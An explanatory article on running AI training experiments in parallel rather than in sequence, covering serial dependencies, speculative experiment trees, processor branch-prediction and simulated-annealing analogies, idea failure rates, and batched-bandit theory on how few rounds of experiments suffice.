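# Running AI Experiments in Parallel Instead of in Sequence: How Much Waiting It Removes and What It Costs

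## Why experiments wait for one another

Parallel experimentation in AI research means starting several experiments at the same time, including some that may prove unnecessary, to spend less time waiting for results. Developers spend a good part of their time waiting because machine learning is largely an experimental science. Nobody can yet calculate which design of a language model (a program that learns to predict the next piece of text) will perform best without training it, so developers train small versions, compare them, and then decide what to train next.

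In one part of such a project, the team might first train a few copies of a small model to pick a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's internal numbers (its parameters). It then uses that rate to compare two architectures, or network layouts. Next, it uses the better architecture to test several data mixtures, which are different proportions of web pages, computer code and mathematics in the training text.

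The order matters because each choice affects the result of the next comparison. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) found that with AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, two recent architectures did best at a learning rate near 0.001 and the standard one at about 0.0003. Fixing either rate in advance would have biased the comparison. The study ran each setting only once, so small differences are weak evidence. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) also found that, on a memory task, the learning rate could determine whether a recurrent model (one that reads text in order into a memory of fixed size) appeared able to solve the task at all.

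Architecture in turn affects data. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) warns that changing the architecture or training settings typically forces developers to work out the data mixture again. The learning rate can also change which dataset is better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small model on a public web dataset and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. The original dataset gave the better model at the lower of two ordinary learning rates, but the stricter version gave the better model at the slightly higher rate. The best learning rate also depends on the data, so the dependence runs both ways, and a team that changes its data late may have to retune settings it chose earlier.

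Teams usually test one change at a time, because if they alter several things at once and see an improvement, they will not know which change caused it. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company built the SmolLM3 model, recommends testing a change against the current baseline, adopting it if it helps, and testing the next change against the new baseline. Each experiment therefore has to wait for the result of the one before it.

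Some teams work on several parts of a model at once. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model whose developers worked on data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the model does not learn from data) in parallel. They then added the results to a baseline in that order, keeping the earlier changes at each step. The new data alone raised all 13 scores they reported. This approach assumes that the parts interact weakly. If they interact strongly, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the version of each part that looks best by itself may not work well with the others.

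### Pretraining, post-training and evaluation

All of these choices belong to *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. SmolLM3, a small model by current standards, was trained on 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The resulting base model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. *Post-training* makes it usable. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* lists the typical stages as fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimization (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning (rewarding answers that score well). Developers *evaluate* the model after any of these stages, including pretraining, and use the results to decide what to do next. The measure that takes the least compute is the loss, the model's error in predicting text, but it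 can mislead. Hugging Face notes that training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because the text is easier to predict, but the resulting model is not necessarily more capable. Developers therefore also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions on knowledge, reasoning or code.

A weakness caused at the start of this sequence may appear only at the end. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, argues that post-training tends to improve skills a model already has and seldom adds missing ones. If so, a team has to return to pretraining to fix some late failures, and every experiment in between has to wait.

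### Rounds and their length

The *serial depth* of a project is the number of experiments that must run one after another because each depends on the previous result. *Breadth* is the number of experiments running at the same time. A *round* is a batch of experiments that a team runs together, reading all the results before choosing the next batch. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a study of AI systems that moderate group discussions, describes a tuning protocol that works in rounds. The experimenters run the options for one setting in parallel, keep the best one, and then move on to the next setting, so four settings take four rounds.

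The possible sequences of experiments form an *experiment tree*, with a new branch for each result that would change what the team tries next. A team that runs its experiments strictly one at a time follows one path down the tree. A *speculative experiment* is one that the team starts before seeing the result that would show whether the experiment is needed, so it sits on a branch the team may never reach. Because the number of branches multiplies at every level, nobody covers a deep tree completely.

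The elapsed time, or wall-clock time, of a project then follows from a simple identity:

**total time = number of rounds × length of a round**

When rounds differ in length, the product becomes a sum:

$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \left( \max_i t_{r,i} + d_r \right)$$

Here $R$ is the number of rounds, $t_{r,i}$ is the running time of experiment $i$ in round $r$, and $d_r$ is the time people need to read the results and prepare the next batch. The formula uses the maximum because a round lasts as long as its slowest experiment. Running more experiments per round can lower $R$, but it doesn't shorten the individual experiments. It may also lengthen each round a little, since the slowest of twenty runs tends to finish later than the slowest of three.

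Running experiments in parallel does not shorten a single training run, because each step adjusts the parameters left by the step before. Hugging Face publishes a sample configuration with 20,000 steps, and at the speed it reports, each step takes between four and five seconds. A second machine can train another model in the meantime, but it cannot run the first model's last 10,000 steps until the first 10,000 are finished.

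Developers can shorten a single run by dividing the work in each step among more processors. SmolLM3's main run took 30 days on 384 graphics processors (GPUs); by simple division, eight of them would have needed almost four years. But processors used this way are unavailable for running other experiments in parallel. Even as computing clusters have grown, training time for leading language models has increased by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to the research group Epoch AI. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms.

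A team can often stop its runs early or make them smaller, at some risk of getting the wrong answer. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters, and found that two of them can swap places during training, so a comparison made halfway can favor the one that ends up worse. Smaller runs can also hide differences between architectures. Allen-Zhu reports that these differences all but disappeared among carefully tuned models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and became measurable at 1 to 2 trillion tokens. One run with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens takes about 40,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), or roughly $100,000. Allen-Zhu also reports that artificial tasks built to test particular skills had already exposed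 the architectural differences in models of under 100 million parameters, at a hundredth of the cost per run or less. Better tests of this kind shorten each round of experiments without running more of them in parallel.

### Three reasons to wait

An experiment has a *budgetary* dependency on another when neither needs the other's result but they share a machine. The dependency is *informational* when the team could already specify the next experiment, and the pending result only shows which candidate is more promising. It is *real* when nobody can specify the next experiment without the result.

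Suppose the team described at the start must choose among three learning rates, two architectures and three data mixtures. Each run is Hugging Face's standard small test, which trains a 1-billion-parameter model for about a day and a half on one machine with eight GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. If the team settles each choice before testing the next, reuses no results and spends no time between rounds, it needs 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 runs.

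| Schedule | Machines | Runs | Rounds | Days | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run at a time | 1 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 2,304 |
| One round for each choice | 3 | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 2,304 |
| Learning rate and architecture together, then data | 6 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 2,592 |
| Every combination at once | 18 | 18 | 1 | 1.5 | 5,184 |

Going from one machine to three removes the budgetary waiting entirely without using more GPU-hours. In practice, the time saved is large. Hugging Face spent 69,120 GPU-hours on test runs for SmolLM3's pretraining, using 192 GPUs for 15 days. One eight-GPU machine would have needed 360 days.

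The schedules in the lower two rows remove informational waiting, but they require more runs. Merging the first two choices takes one extra run and saves a day and a half. It also makes the comparison fairer, because each architecture is tested at every learning rate; Allen-Zhu tunes the learning rate of every model for this reason. Saving the next day and a half takes nine more runs. A team without 18 machines could instead run the six combinations of learning rate and architecture while testing the three data mixtures on the combination it expects to win. If it guesses right half the time, it finishes in 2.25 days on average and uses 10.5 runs. Running more experiments at once therefore removes informational waiting only to the extent that the team has enough compute for the losing branches or can predict the winning one.

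Even the full grid covers only the settings chosen in advance. If the highest of the three learning rates works best, it makes sense to try a higher one, and that takes another round.

If the winning configuration's loss jumps partway through a longer run, the team has to read the logs before it can design the next experiment, which must fix the fault. With three spare machines, the team could guess three possible causes beforehand and start a run with a remedy for each. A correct guess saves a day and a half. If all three are wrong, the team has used 864 GPU-hours and waits as long as it would have without guessing. Post-training depends even more strictly on pretraining, because it starts from the parameters that pretraining produces. The closest the team can come to guessing there is to practice on an older or smaller model.

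The line between informational and real dependencies shifts with how much the researchers can foresee. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) follows an AI agent as it improves an image model. Switching to lower-precision arithmetic looked like a minor gain in speed, but it also cut memory use from 14.3 to 4.1 gigabytes. That made deeper networks feasible, and a technique that blends training images began to help once the network was deeper. Accuracy rose from 82.38 to 84.03 percent, and removing any one of the three changes undid the gain. A single round that tested each change separately would have missed this gain. Anyone who foresaw it could have launched the whole combination as one speculative run, but there was little reason to think of it beforehand.

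A better test can sometimes remove a dependency without a broader set of experiments. Wang and colleagues found that when they trained small models at a very low learning rate, the ranking of 23 datasets agreed closely with the ranking from larger, fully tuned models (a rank correlation above 0.95). A data team that trusts this result can compare datasets without waiting for someone to tune the learning rate. Wang and colleagues tested only models of up to 1 billion parameters, and they think that data and hyperparameters should eventually be tuned jointly.

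### When AI systems do the research

Research agents, AI systems that propose, code, run and interpret experiments on their own, mostly shorten the part of a round that people spend thinking and programming. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure that agents now complete, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Suppose a project has ten rounds, each with a day and a half of training and a day and a half of human work, for a total of 30 days. If the human work goes 30 times faster, the project still takes 15.5 days, because training takes 15 of them. Speeding up the human work further would save at most half a day, so only fewer rounds or shorter training runs would help much.

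Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews in which five researchers from leading AI companies considered a similar case: 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) also lists it as one of the limits on automated research. The interviewees guessed that 900 times as much thinking would speed up overall progress by a factor of 2 to 20. This is weak evidence, because only five people answered a hypothetical question, and the wide range shows how unsure they were.

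Agents also have to choose experiments worth running. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to find a training method as good as one that human researchers had just discovered. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

Waiting has not stopped research from speeding up so far. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of research at the AI company Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the study found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic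 has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Estimates differ on how much of this comes from faster thinking. METR credits AI with 80 percent of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this brings AI's share below half.

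## The cost of running follow-up experiments before results are known

With enough machines, a team could start every follow-up it might need before the current experiment finishes. Suppose each experiment has $b$ possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment. Staying one step ahead then takes $b$ speculative runs. Staying two steps ahead takes another $b^2$, because each of those runs has $b$ possible results of its own. For $d$ steps of lookahead, the total is

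$$b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b\,(b^d - 1)}{b - 1}$$

If each experiment has two possible results, running every possible follow-up three steps ahead requires 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 speculative runs, and only three of them follow from the results that actually occur. Looking ten steps ahead requires 2,046 runs, of which only ten do. With five possible results per experiment, looking four steps ahead requires 780 runs.

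Hugging Face's small test run takes a day and a half and 288 GPU-hours. If every experiment is that size, an experiment and three follow-ups run in sequence take six days and 1,152 GPU-hours. Running the first experiment and every possible follow-up at once takes a day and a half and 4,320 GPU-hours. With ten follow-ups, the sequence takes 16.5 days and 3,168 GPU-hours, while running everything at once takes 589,536 GPU-hours. At about $2.50 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by Allen-Zhu's figures, the team would pay almost $1.5 million instead of about $8,000 to save 15 days.

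Turning the formula around gives the number of serial steps that $N$ simultaneous runs can cover, counting the current experiment as one of them:

$$k = \log_b\big(N(b-1) + 1\big)$$

With two possible results this is $\log_2(N+1)$, so doubling the number of machines adds only about one step. In a long project, researchers can cover a few levels of the tree, read the results, and start a new tree from the point they have reached, instead of covering the whole tree in advance. The table shows the effect on a project with a serial depth of 60 and two possible results per experiment.

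| Machines | Steps per round | Rounds | Days | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 30 | 45 | 90 |
| 7 | 3 | 20 | 30 | 140 |
| 15 | 4 | 15 | 22.5 | 225 |
| 63 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 630 |
| 1,023 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 6,138 |

Halving the time takes only 50 percent more runs. Cutting the last six days, from 15 to nine, takes almost ten times as many. With five possible results per experiment, even the first halving triples the number of runs. The 192 GPUs that Hugging Face used for its tests make up 24 of these machines, enough to cover four steps of a two-way tree but not five.

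### Choosing the likeliest branches

Processor designers have faced the same problem for decades. Programs contain many branches, where the next instructions depend on a calculation that is still running. A processor can wait for the result or start on instructions it may not need. Most processors predict the outcome of each branch and continue down the predicted path, a method called single-path execution. Eager execution instead follows both sides of every branch. *Disjoint Eager Execution* (Uht and Sindagi, 1995) describes a method that gives each free slot in the hardware to the unexplored path the program is most likely to need.

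Their example has six slots and a predictor that is right 70 percent of the time. The chance that the program will need a path is the product of the chances along the way to it, and adding up these chances for all six slots gives the expected number of useful steps. Single-path execution makes six guesses in a row:

$$0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + 0.240 + 0.168 + 0.118 \approx 2.06$$

Eager execution covers both sides of the first branch and all four paths beyond them:

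$$0.7 + 0.3 + 0.49 + 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 2.00$$

Disjoint eager execution begins with the same three guesses as single-path execution. A fourth guess in a row would be right only 24 percent of the time, while the unlikely side of the first branch has a 30 percent chance, so that side gets the fourth slot:

$$0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + 0.3 + 0.240 + 0.21 \approx 2.28$$

These are the six highest probabilities in the tree, so no other use of six slots does better. A path is never more likely than the one leading to it, so the rule never selects a path before its predecessor.

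In a research project, a slot is a machine and a path is a follow-up experiment. A team that expects each result correctly 70 percent of the time should use its first three spare machines on the sequence it expects, and the fourth on the experiment it would need if its first guess is wrong. The same sums for other cases show how much depends on the quality of the guesses:

| Chance of a correct guess | Slots | Single path | Eager | Disjoint eager |
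|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 0.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 6 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.28 |
| 70% | 14 | 2.32 | 3.00 | 3.43 |
| 90% | 6 | 4.22 | 2.00 | 4.22 |
| 90% | 14 | 6.94 | 3.00 | 6.94 |

The best plan is to cover every possible result when guesses are right only half the time. If they are right 90 percent of the time and there are only a few slots, all of the slots should go to the expected sequence. Better guesses also help more than extra slots. Starting from six slots and guesses that are right 70 percent of the time, adding eight slots gains about one useful step, while raising accuracy to 90 percent gains about two.

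*Branch Effect Reduction Techniques* (Uht, Sindagi and Somanathan, 1997) reports speedups from simulations on five standard test programs, with a predictor that was right about 90 percent of the time. Eager execution ran up to 7.6 times as fast as a strictly sequential machine, and disjoint eager execution 8.5 times. Both figures include the gain from running instructions in parallel within a path, so they aren't directly comparable to the step counts in the table. The speedup reached 31.9 times only when the simulated processor also identified work that did not depend on the branch. Perfect branch prediction would have given a speedup of 53.8 times.

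*Minimal Control Dependencies (MCD) Tutorial* (Uht, 1997) gives the example of a seven-line program whose first line decides only whether the second line runs. Lines three to seven run either way, yet a conventional processor treats them all as dependent on the first. Recognizing this kind of independence gave a speedup of just 2.1 by itself, but it made speculation far more productive, because a wrong guess no longer forced the processor to discard everything after it. The equivalent for a research team is an experiment it will need whatever the pending result is.

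### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing, a search method for problems with too many solutions to check one by one, is closer to research because it proceeds by trial and error. To find a short route through several hundred cities, the program starts with any route, makes a small random change, and measures the new length. It always keeps a shorter route, and it keeps a longer one with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the added length and $T$ is a "temperature". The program gradually lowers the temperature, so it accepts many longer routes at first and rejects nearly all of them later. The steps have to run in sequence because each change is made to the route kept in the previous step.

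A program with several processors can prepare for both decisions by trying the next change on both the old route and the new one. This produces a tree with two branches at each step, and the speedup matches the formula. In *Parallel Simulated Annealing* (1988), Chamberlain, Edelman and colleagues found in simulations that the speedup grew roughly as $\log_2 N$ on $N$ processors. In *Parallel Simulated Annealing Using Speculative Computation* (1991), Witte, Chamberlain and Franklin built such a program on a parallel computer and found that its speedup could somewhat exceed the logarithm while it made exactly the same decisions as the serial version. A program can do this by assigning more processors to the likelier decision.

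*Parallel N-ary Speculative Computation of Simulated Annealing* (1995) reports a speedup of more than 20 on 100 processors, for routes through 100 to 500 cities, although $\log_2 P$ is only about 6.6 for that many processors. Its method runs 100 successive iterations at once instead of using the two-way tree. If they all start from the same route, their results are valid only until the program accepts a change, and it must then redo the later iterations from the new route. A twentyfold speedup therefore requires the program to reject at least 95 percent of changes, which is more likely at low temperatures.

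A program can also estimate each decision separately. *Accelerating MCMC via Parallel Predictive Prefetching* (Angelino, Kohler and colleagues, 2014) did this for Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that use similar accept-or-reject steps to draw samples from a probability distribution. The program estimates each pending decision from part of the data, assigns processors to the most likely paths, and reassigns them as the estimates improve. Early in a run, the speedup was close to proportional to the number of cores, up to 64, but it later fell back to the logarithm of that number. A research team could do something similar by watching the early part of a training run and stopping follow-ups that no longer look likely to matter.

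*PreSTO* (Jiang, Theodoropoulos and Deng, 2026) applied speculation to a method that improves a language model's answer by repeatedly rewriting its ending and accepting or rejecting the new version. Across seven datasets, 67 to 95 percent of the branches examined were within one percentage point of certainty. In one test, choosing the likely branches was 1.25 to 1.37 times as fast as covering the tree level by level. The median speedup over the original method was only 1.71 times. Speculation reduced the number of model calls by a much larger factor, but each call took longer because it had to process several versions at once. Speculative experiments likewise save less time if they have to share hardware with the experiment they follow.

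### When most ideas fail

A team that improves a baseline one change at a time is in much the same position as an annealing program that rejects most changes. It tests an idea, finds no gain, and tests the next idea on the same baseline. Let $q$ be the probability that an idea fails, and suppose the team tests $n$ ideas at once. If it had worked in sequence, it would have run the second test on this baseline only if the first idea failed, which has probability $q$. It would have run the third only if the first two failed, which has probability $q^2$, and so on. One round of $n$ tests therefore covers, on average,

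$$1 + q + q^2 + \dots + q^{n-1} = \frac{1 - q^n}{1 - q}$$

serial steps. If 90 percent of ideas fail, ten tests cover 6.5 steps. If half fail, ten tests cover only 2.0, because the team will usually find an improvement among the first few ideas, and the remaining tests will have used a baseline that it would already have replaced. However many tests the team runs, the result cannot exceed $1/(1-q)$.

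| Share of ideas that fail | 10 tests at once | 50 tests at once | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 77% | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 97% | 8.8 | 26 | 33 |

The second row corresponds to a case that Angelino and colleagues discuss, where a sampling program accepts 23 percent of its proposed changes but computes ahead only for the case where each change is rejected. The program runs about 4 times faster on 16 cores, and adding more cores barely increases the speedup.

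An experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggests that failure rates in research can be very high. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy let an AI agent work for two days on training a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a failure rate of about 97 percent. Together, the 20 changes made a larger model train 11 percent faster. At that failure rate, rounds of 50 tests would have covered the same 700 steps in about 27 rounds, with a little under twice as many runs. This estimate assumes that the agent could have proposed 50 ideas at a time without seeing any of their results, whereas Karpathy's agent learned from its earlier experiments. It also assumes a constant failure rate. If the agent found most of its improvements early, large rounds would have worked less well at the beginning and better toward the end.

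Parallel testing saves the most time when improvements are rare. A mature project that already has the obvious improvements in its baseline can test many ideas at once and lose little. A new project where half the ideas work soon has to stop and update its baseline.

### How research differs

These calculations treat a result as one of a few known outcomes, and $b$ counts only those that would change the next experiment. A training run produces a loss and often a set of benchmark scores, so the number of distinct results is practically unlimited, but small differences in loss often would not change the next experiment.

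*ASAP* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to tune hyperparameters. While a run is in progress, a language model predicts its score, and the system chooses the next settings to test as if the prediction were correct. If the real score is close enough, the system keeps its choice, so all scores near the prediction count as a single branch. Otherwise it chooses again. Speculation did not noticeably worsen the settings the system found, but the savings were modest. On nine tasks with short runs, it saved about 10 percent of the time per trial, and at most 25.6 percent. On deep-learning tasks, with runs of two minutes to 48 hours, it saved only a few percent. The system looks one step ahead and speculates only about which settings to try. It never starts the next training run early, so it cannot save training time.

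A harder problem is that researchers may not know the branches in advance. Both continuations of a branch are already in the processor's program, and an annealing program can generate its next random change at almost no cost. Suppose that at each step the right follow-up is on a team's list of candidates with probability $c$. Even with enough machines to run everything on the list, the team can look ahead on average by no more than

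$$c + c^2 + c^3 + \dots = \frac{c}{1-c}$$

steps. That is four steps if the list contains the right experiment 80 percent of the time, and one step if it does so half the time. More machines cannot raise this limit. A longer list can, but it also makes the tree wider.

Different results often call for the same next experiment, which also makes the tree smaller because two branches merge and one run serves both. If every path leads to one of the same two experiments at each step, looking ahead ten steps takes 20 speculative runs instead of 2,046. If every path leads to the same experiment at each step, the team needs ten runs, and none of them is speculative because the choice of experiment doesn't depend on earlier results. The only reason to wait would be a shortage of machines.

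Whether branches merge depends largely on whether improvements add up. Suppose a team plans to test change A and then change B. B should go on top of A if A works, and on the old baseline if A fails. When B brings the same gain in both cases, one test of B is enough, and the team can run it alongside the test of A. If this holds for all ten ideas in a round, the round covers ten serial steps whatever the failure rate. Merging helps most when many ideas work. At a failure rate of 50 percent, ten tests cover ten steps instead of two.

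Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested whether the gains from five published changes to a small language model add up. Sengupta trained a balanced selection of 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each twice with different random starting values, and compared the average loss with and without each change. Four of the five changes helped, and their gains mostly added up. The model with all five had the lowest loss of the 16.

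The exceptions were still large enough to affect decisions. Adding a gate to the attention layers lowered the loss by 0.019 when Sengupta tested it on the plain baseline, but it made almost no difference on average across the combinations. If effects involving three or more changes are negligible, then in the strongest interactions between two changes, one altered the benefit of the other by about 0.024, which is more than the average benefit of the weakest of the four useful changes. The models had only about 50 million active parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

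The 32 runs could fit into one round once the team has chosen learning rates. Adding the changes to a baseline one at a time, also with two runs per version, would take 12 runs but five rounds. The formula for failed ideas would have discouraged parallel testing here, because with a failure rate of 20 percent, five simultaneous tests cover only about 1.25 steps. The experiment did much better because the formula counts every test after the first success as wasted, and most of those tests were still informative here.

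Gains do not always combine so well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an older type of language model with a modern one and finds that the changes between them made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separately measured gains would have predicted 21.7 times. A team that tests improvements in parallel and multiplies the results may therefore expect almost three times the efficiency it will get.

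Some changes nearly cancel each other when combined. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines ways to get more out of a limited amount of training text. The baseline reached a loss of 4.015, and a method called offset prediction lowered it to 3.890. Adding 15 percent token masking to offset prediction raised the loss to 4.004, erasing almost the entire gain. Adding right-to-left training instead lowered the loss further, to 3.841.

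A team can catch such conflicts with one more round. Suppose it tests ten ideas against a baseline and five of them help. In the next round, it can train one model with all five changes and five models that each leave one out. If a model improves when a change is left out, that change is hurting the combination. The two rounds take 17 runs, while a baseline and ten successive tests take 11. The procedure can still miss changes that help only in combination, like the three that improved the image model in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*.

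## How few rounds of experiments can be enough: results from theory

Mathematicians have worked out how many rounds of experiments certain idealized problems require. In some problems, a few rounds do nearly as well as a million experiments run one after another, but in others, even running a million experiments per round barely reduces the number of rounds needed.

### Finding a threshold

Suppose a setting has a million possible values, and those below some unknown threshold work while those above it fail. A researcher who runs one test at a time can find the threshold in 20 rounds by testing the middle value, discarding half of the range, and repeating. With nine tests at a time, the researcher can split the range into ten equal parts, see which part contains the threshold, and split that part again.

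| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

Snir (1985), in *On Parallel Searching*, proved that no schedule can guarantee fewer rounds. With $p$ tests per round, finding the threshold among $m$ possible positions takes

$$\frac{\log m}{\log (p+1)}$$

rounds, rounded up. A round of $p$ tests is therefore worth $\log_2(p+1)$ tests in sequence, the same as in an experiment tree with two results per experiment. *Optimal sequential and parallel search for finding a root* (1977) gives a similar figure, about $1 + \log r$ for $r$ simultaneous tests, for finding where a rising curve crosses zero.

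Cutting the number of rounds from 20 to six takes 2.7 times as many tests, and cutting it from three to two takes almost seven times as many. The number of rounds can fall so low because even a fully sequential search needs only 20 yes-or-no answers to single out one value in a million.

Some debugging works this way. Suppose a model's benchmark score collapsed at some point in a long training run, and the team saved 1,000 checkpoints, or copies of the model, along the way. If the team tests one checkpoint at a time, it needs ten rounds to find where the collapse happened. If it tests 31 at a time, it needs two rounds and 62 tests.

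A learning rate usually has a best value with worse results on both sides, rather than a threshold. If a team tries nine evenly spaced values, the best value must lie between the winner's two neighbors, a fifth of the original range. A second round of nine within that range narrows it to a 25th of the original. *Optimal Search for a Maximum with Sequences of Simultaneous Function Evaluations* gives the best placement for any number of rounds and any number of experiments per round.

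### Choosing among noisy options

These methods assume that every test gives the right answer. Training runs are less reliable, because two runs with identical settings but different random starting values end with slightly different losses. Researchers therefore have to repeat experiments and decide how many times to test each option.

The standard model of this problem is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. A decision maker chooses among several options again and again, and each choice brings a random payoff whose average depends on the option. The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the expected payoff lost by not choosing the best option every time:

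$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[\mu_{\pi_t}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of trials, $\mu^*$ is the average payoff of the best option, and $\mu_{\pi_t}$ is the average payoff of the option chosen in trial $t$. If one medical treatment has a cure rate 10 percentage points higher than another, and 500 patients receive the worse one, the regret is 50 cures.

Doctors in a clinical trial treat patients in groups and cannot wait for each patient's result before treating the next. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) examines how much regret this adds with two treatments. The paper's method splits each group evenly between the treatments until a statistical test shows that one is better, then gives that one to everyone afterward. If the test is still undecided before the last group, that whole group receives the treatment with the higher average so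 far, since there are no later patients who could benefit from more information.

A decision maker who sees every result before the next choice has a worst-case regret of about $\sqrt{T}$. With $M$ batches, the method of Perchet and colleagues achieves about

$$T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

The table shows what this means for a million trials, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Batches | Exponent of $T$ | Worst-case regret |
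|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/2 | 1,000 |

The batches have to grow quickly. After $n$ trials, a decision maker can detect a difference of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ between the options. Any difference still undetected after the first $t_1$ trials is therefore at most about $1/\sqrt{t_1}$, and continuing to split the trials evenly up to trial $t_2$ adds a loss of at most about $t_2/\sqrt{t_1}$. The best batch sizes make the worst possible loss equal in every batch. With three batches and a million trials, the first batch ends after about 2,700 trials and the second after about 139,000.

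Each extra batch more than halves the gap between the exponent and 1/2, so the number of batches needed to come close to $\sqrt{T}$ grows only as $\log \log T$. The value of $\log_2 \log_2 T$ is 4.3 for a million trials and 4.9 for a billion. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends the result to more than two options and proves that adjusting the batch sizes in response to earlier results barely helps.

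Two recent papers find the same growth rate in harder versions of the problem. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) covers options on a continuous scale where similar settings give similar payoffs, as is usually true of learning rates. About $\log \log T$ batches are again enough, and flexible batch sizes again make almost no difference in the worst case. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) studies a decision maker who does not know in advance how often the options are nearly tied. With about $\log \log T$ batches, not knowing this barely reduces performance, but with a small enough fraction of that number, it reduces performance substantially.

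A stricter standard requires more batches. When one option is clearly better, the regret of a fully sequential method grows only as $\log T$. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a method whose regret with $B$ batches is larger by a factor of about $T^{1/B}$. For a million trials, that factor is 100 with three batches, 10 with six, and 2 with 20. About $\log T$ batches are enough to match the sequential method to within a constant factor, and no method can do it with many fewer.

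Regret is the right measure when every trial affects a patient or a customer. In research, a run with a bad setting costs as much compute as a run with a good one, and what matters is how many runs the team needs to identify the best option. Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, studied this as a problem about coins: given $n$ coins that land heads with different, unknown probabilities, find the one most likely to land heads. If the best coin leads the next by at least $\Delta$, their method needs on the order of

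$$\frac{n}{\Delta^2}\left(\log^{(r)} n + \log \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

tosses in $r$ rounds, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error and $\log^{(r)}$ means taking the logarithm $r$ times. For 65,536 coins, this repeated logarithm is 16 with one round, 4 with two, 2 with three, and 1 with four. Four rounds are therefore about as economical as any number of rounds, and Agarwal and colleagues calculate that five are enough for any realistic number of coins.

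A single round requires many tosses of every coin, because some of the thousands of mediocre coins will have lucky streaks that only many tosses can rule out. With more rounds, a few tosses of each coin are enough to discard many of them, and the tosses saved go to the rest. Earlier methods dropped half of the coins in each round, as successive halving does with training runs, and needed 16 rounds for 65,536 coins. The newer method discards a larger share each time, because it can measure the remaining coins more and more precisely.

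Comparing thousands of prompts on a benchmark is close to this problem, since each answer is either right or wrong. But the method requires $\Delta$ in advance, and a team seldom knows how far ahead the best prompt will be. Tuynman and Degenne (2025), in *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration*, studied the case where $\Delta$ is unknown. Their method takes at most five batches if the number of samples the problem requires is known. Otherwise, the number of batches has to grow almost in proportion to the logarithm of the required number of samples, unless the method uses far more samples than necessary.

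This is because a team has to discover how hard its problem is. A difference one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many repetitions to detect. A team that starts with enough repetitions to detect the larger difference and quadruples the number each round needs four more rounds to detect the smaller one. It could start with enough to detect the smaller difference, but if the difference turned out to be large, 99 percent of those repetitions would have been unnecessary.

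### Searching in many dimensions

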